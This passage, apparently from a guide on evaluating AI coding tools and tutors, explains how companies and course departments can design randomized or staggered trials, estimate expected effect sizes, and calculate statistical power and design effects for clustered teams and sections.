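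A company can't always wait to assign a measure at random, for example when a client demands a rule. If departments adopt the rule at different times for reasons unrelated to their performance, the company can compare early and late departments, as Chen and Stratton did with firms. The comparison assumes that the departments would have changed in the same way without the rule. The company can check whether they did so in the months before any of them adopted it, but this doesn't guarantee that they would have continued to.

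### How large an effect to expect

A company needs a larger test to detect a smaller effect. A meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues gives a rough scale for these effects. Across 14 studies of productivity, programmers with AI did better by an average of 0.33 standard deviations (SD), with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.58 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 SD means the average programmer with AI would do better than about 63% of those without it.

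The average effect was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two could be due to chance. The search for studies ended in December 2025, so these results don't cover the agents of 2026, which may have larger effects.

These figures compare having AI with not having it. Developers who attend a workshop already have AI, so the workshop will probably have a smaller effect on their overall productivity. Its effect on the skill it teaches could be larger, as in Xiao and colleagues' trial, where lessons clearly improved students' prompts but not their exam scores.

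For learning, the relevant figure comes from studies that barred AI from the exam, where the effect was −0.06 SD, or practically nothing. The overall average of 0.14 SD also includes studies that let the AI group use AI in the exam, where the effect was 0.76 SD.

### The arithmetic for 200 developers

Developers in one team share a manager, a code base and habits, so their scores tend to be similar. The within-team correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if teammates' scores are no more alike than those of developers from different teams, and 1 if everyone in a team has the same score. Suppose it is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the variation in scores lies between teams. The company can replace this assumption with a figure from its June test.

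Because teammates are alike, the tenth person in a team adds less information than the first. The design effect shows how much this costs. It is 1 plus the correlation multiplied by the number of other people in the team:

1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9

Dividing 200 by 1.9 gives an effective sample of about 105, so the test is as informative as one in which the company randomly assigned 105 unconnected people.

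Even if the workshop had no effect, the averages of the two groups would differ a little by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For two equal groups, it is 2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, or about 0.195 SD here.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually count a difference as detected only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. To meet both standards, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

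2.8 × 0.195 ≈ 0.55 SD

A stricter calculation that allows for having only 20 teams gives about 0.58. If developers find half the planted faults on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the workshop would have to raise the average to about 61% for the company to have a good chance of noticing the improvement.

Baseline data help because part of the difference between developers in December was already there in June. If June and December scores have a correlation of 0.7, the June scores account for about half of the variation in December. The company can subtract this part and compare what remains, which lowers the smallest detectable effect from 0.55 to 0.39 SD. This assumes that June scores predict differences between teams as well as they predict differences between teammates. With a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.47 SD.

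| Design, with a within-team correlation of 0.1 | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power (SD) |
|---|---|
| 4 teams of 10 | 1.2 |
| 20 teams of 10 | 0.55 |
| 20 teams of 10, with a good baseline | 0.39 |
| 20 teams of 20 | 0.48 |
| 40 teams of 10 | 0.39 |
| 55 teams of 10 | 0.33 |
| 165 teams of 10 | 0.19 |

Adding teams helps more than adding people to existing teams. The fourth and fifth designs both have 400 developers, but the one with more teams can detect a smaller effect. A typical pilot, in which two teams try a measure and two do not, would usually miss even the average effect found in the laboratory.

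With 20 teams and no baseline, the company would miss a true effect of 0.33 SD about six times in ten, and one of 0.19 SD more than eight times in ten. If it did detect the smaller effect, it would overestimate it at least twofold, because only an observed difference of 0.38 SD or more would pass the 5% threshold. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a field trial of coding assistants with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, which found an average productivity gain of 26%.

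A company with 20 teams should therefore report a range along with its estimate. If the trained teams did better by 0.2 SD, the plausible range would run from −0.18 to 0.58. The test would be too small to distinguish slight harm from a large benefit, so it would not show that the workshop had failed. The company could train the late teams anyway, because the workshop takes only half a day, and use their June and December scores when it tests the next version. It should ask for stronger evidence before adopting a measure that takes every developer an hour a week, such as a second approval for every change.

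### Adapting the design to course sections

Course sections resemble teams because the students share an instructor and talk to each other. Suppose a department tests an AI tutor in an introductory course with 12 sections of 25 students. With the same correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, the 300 students count as about 88 independent students, and the smallest detectable effect is about 0.60 SD. The average effects in Maier and colleagues' results for exams without AI are all much smaller.

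The department can learn more by randomly assigning individual students when the measure allows it. Xiao and colleagues' trial of prompting lessons is a good model. With 300 students in two groups and no need to adjust for similarity between classmates, such a trial could detect an effect of about 0.32 SD. This design would not work for a rule about AI in homework, because students in the same section are unlikely to follow two different rules without comparing them.

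If a rule or tutor applies to whole sections, the department could use it in six sections in weeks 3 to 7 and in the other six after a common midterm. If an instructor teaches two sections, one should start early and the other late, so that a strict marker or a gifted teacher affects both groups. The midterm should be supervised and taken without AI, and staff should mark it without knowing which section a student is in. A short supervised test in week 2 can be the baseline.

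Students who drop out don't take the midterm. If eight leave the early sections and 20 leave the late ones, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable, so the department should report both numbers next to the scores. The department should also tell students that it is comparing sections, and its ethics committee should approve the plan before term.

One term will rarely be enough. If the department repeats the comparison for three terms, keeping the same rule and kind of midterm and drawing new lots each time, it will have 36 sections and could detect an effect of about 0.34 SD, or roughly 0.25 SD with a good baseline. The underlying model will probably change over the three terms, so staff should record which version students used in each. If the tutor helps in the first term but not in the third, they will then know whether to look at the model or at their own teaching.
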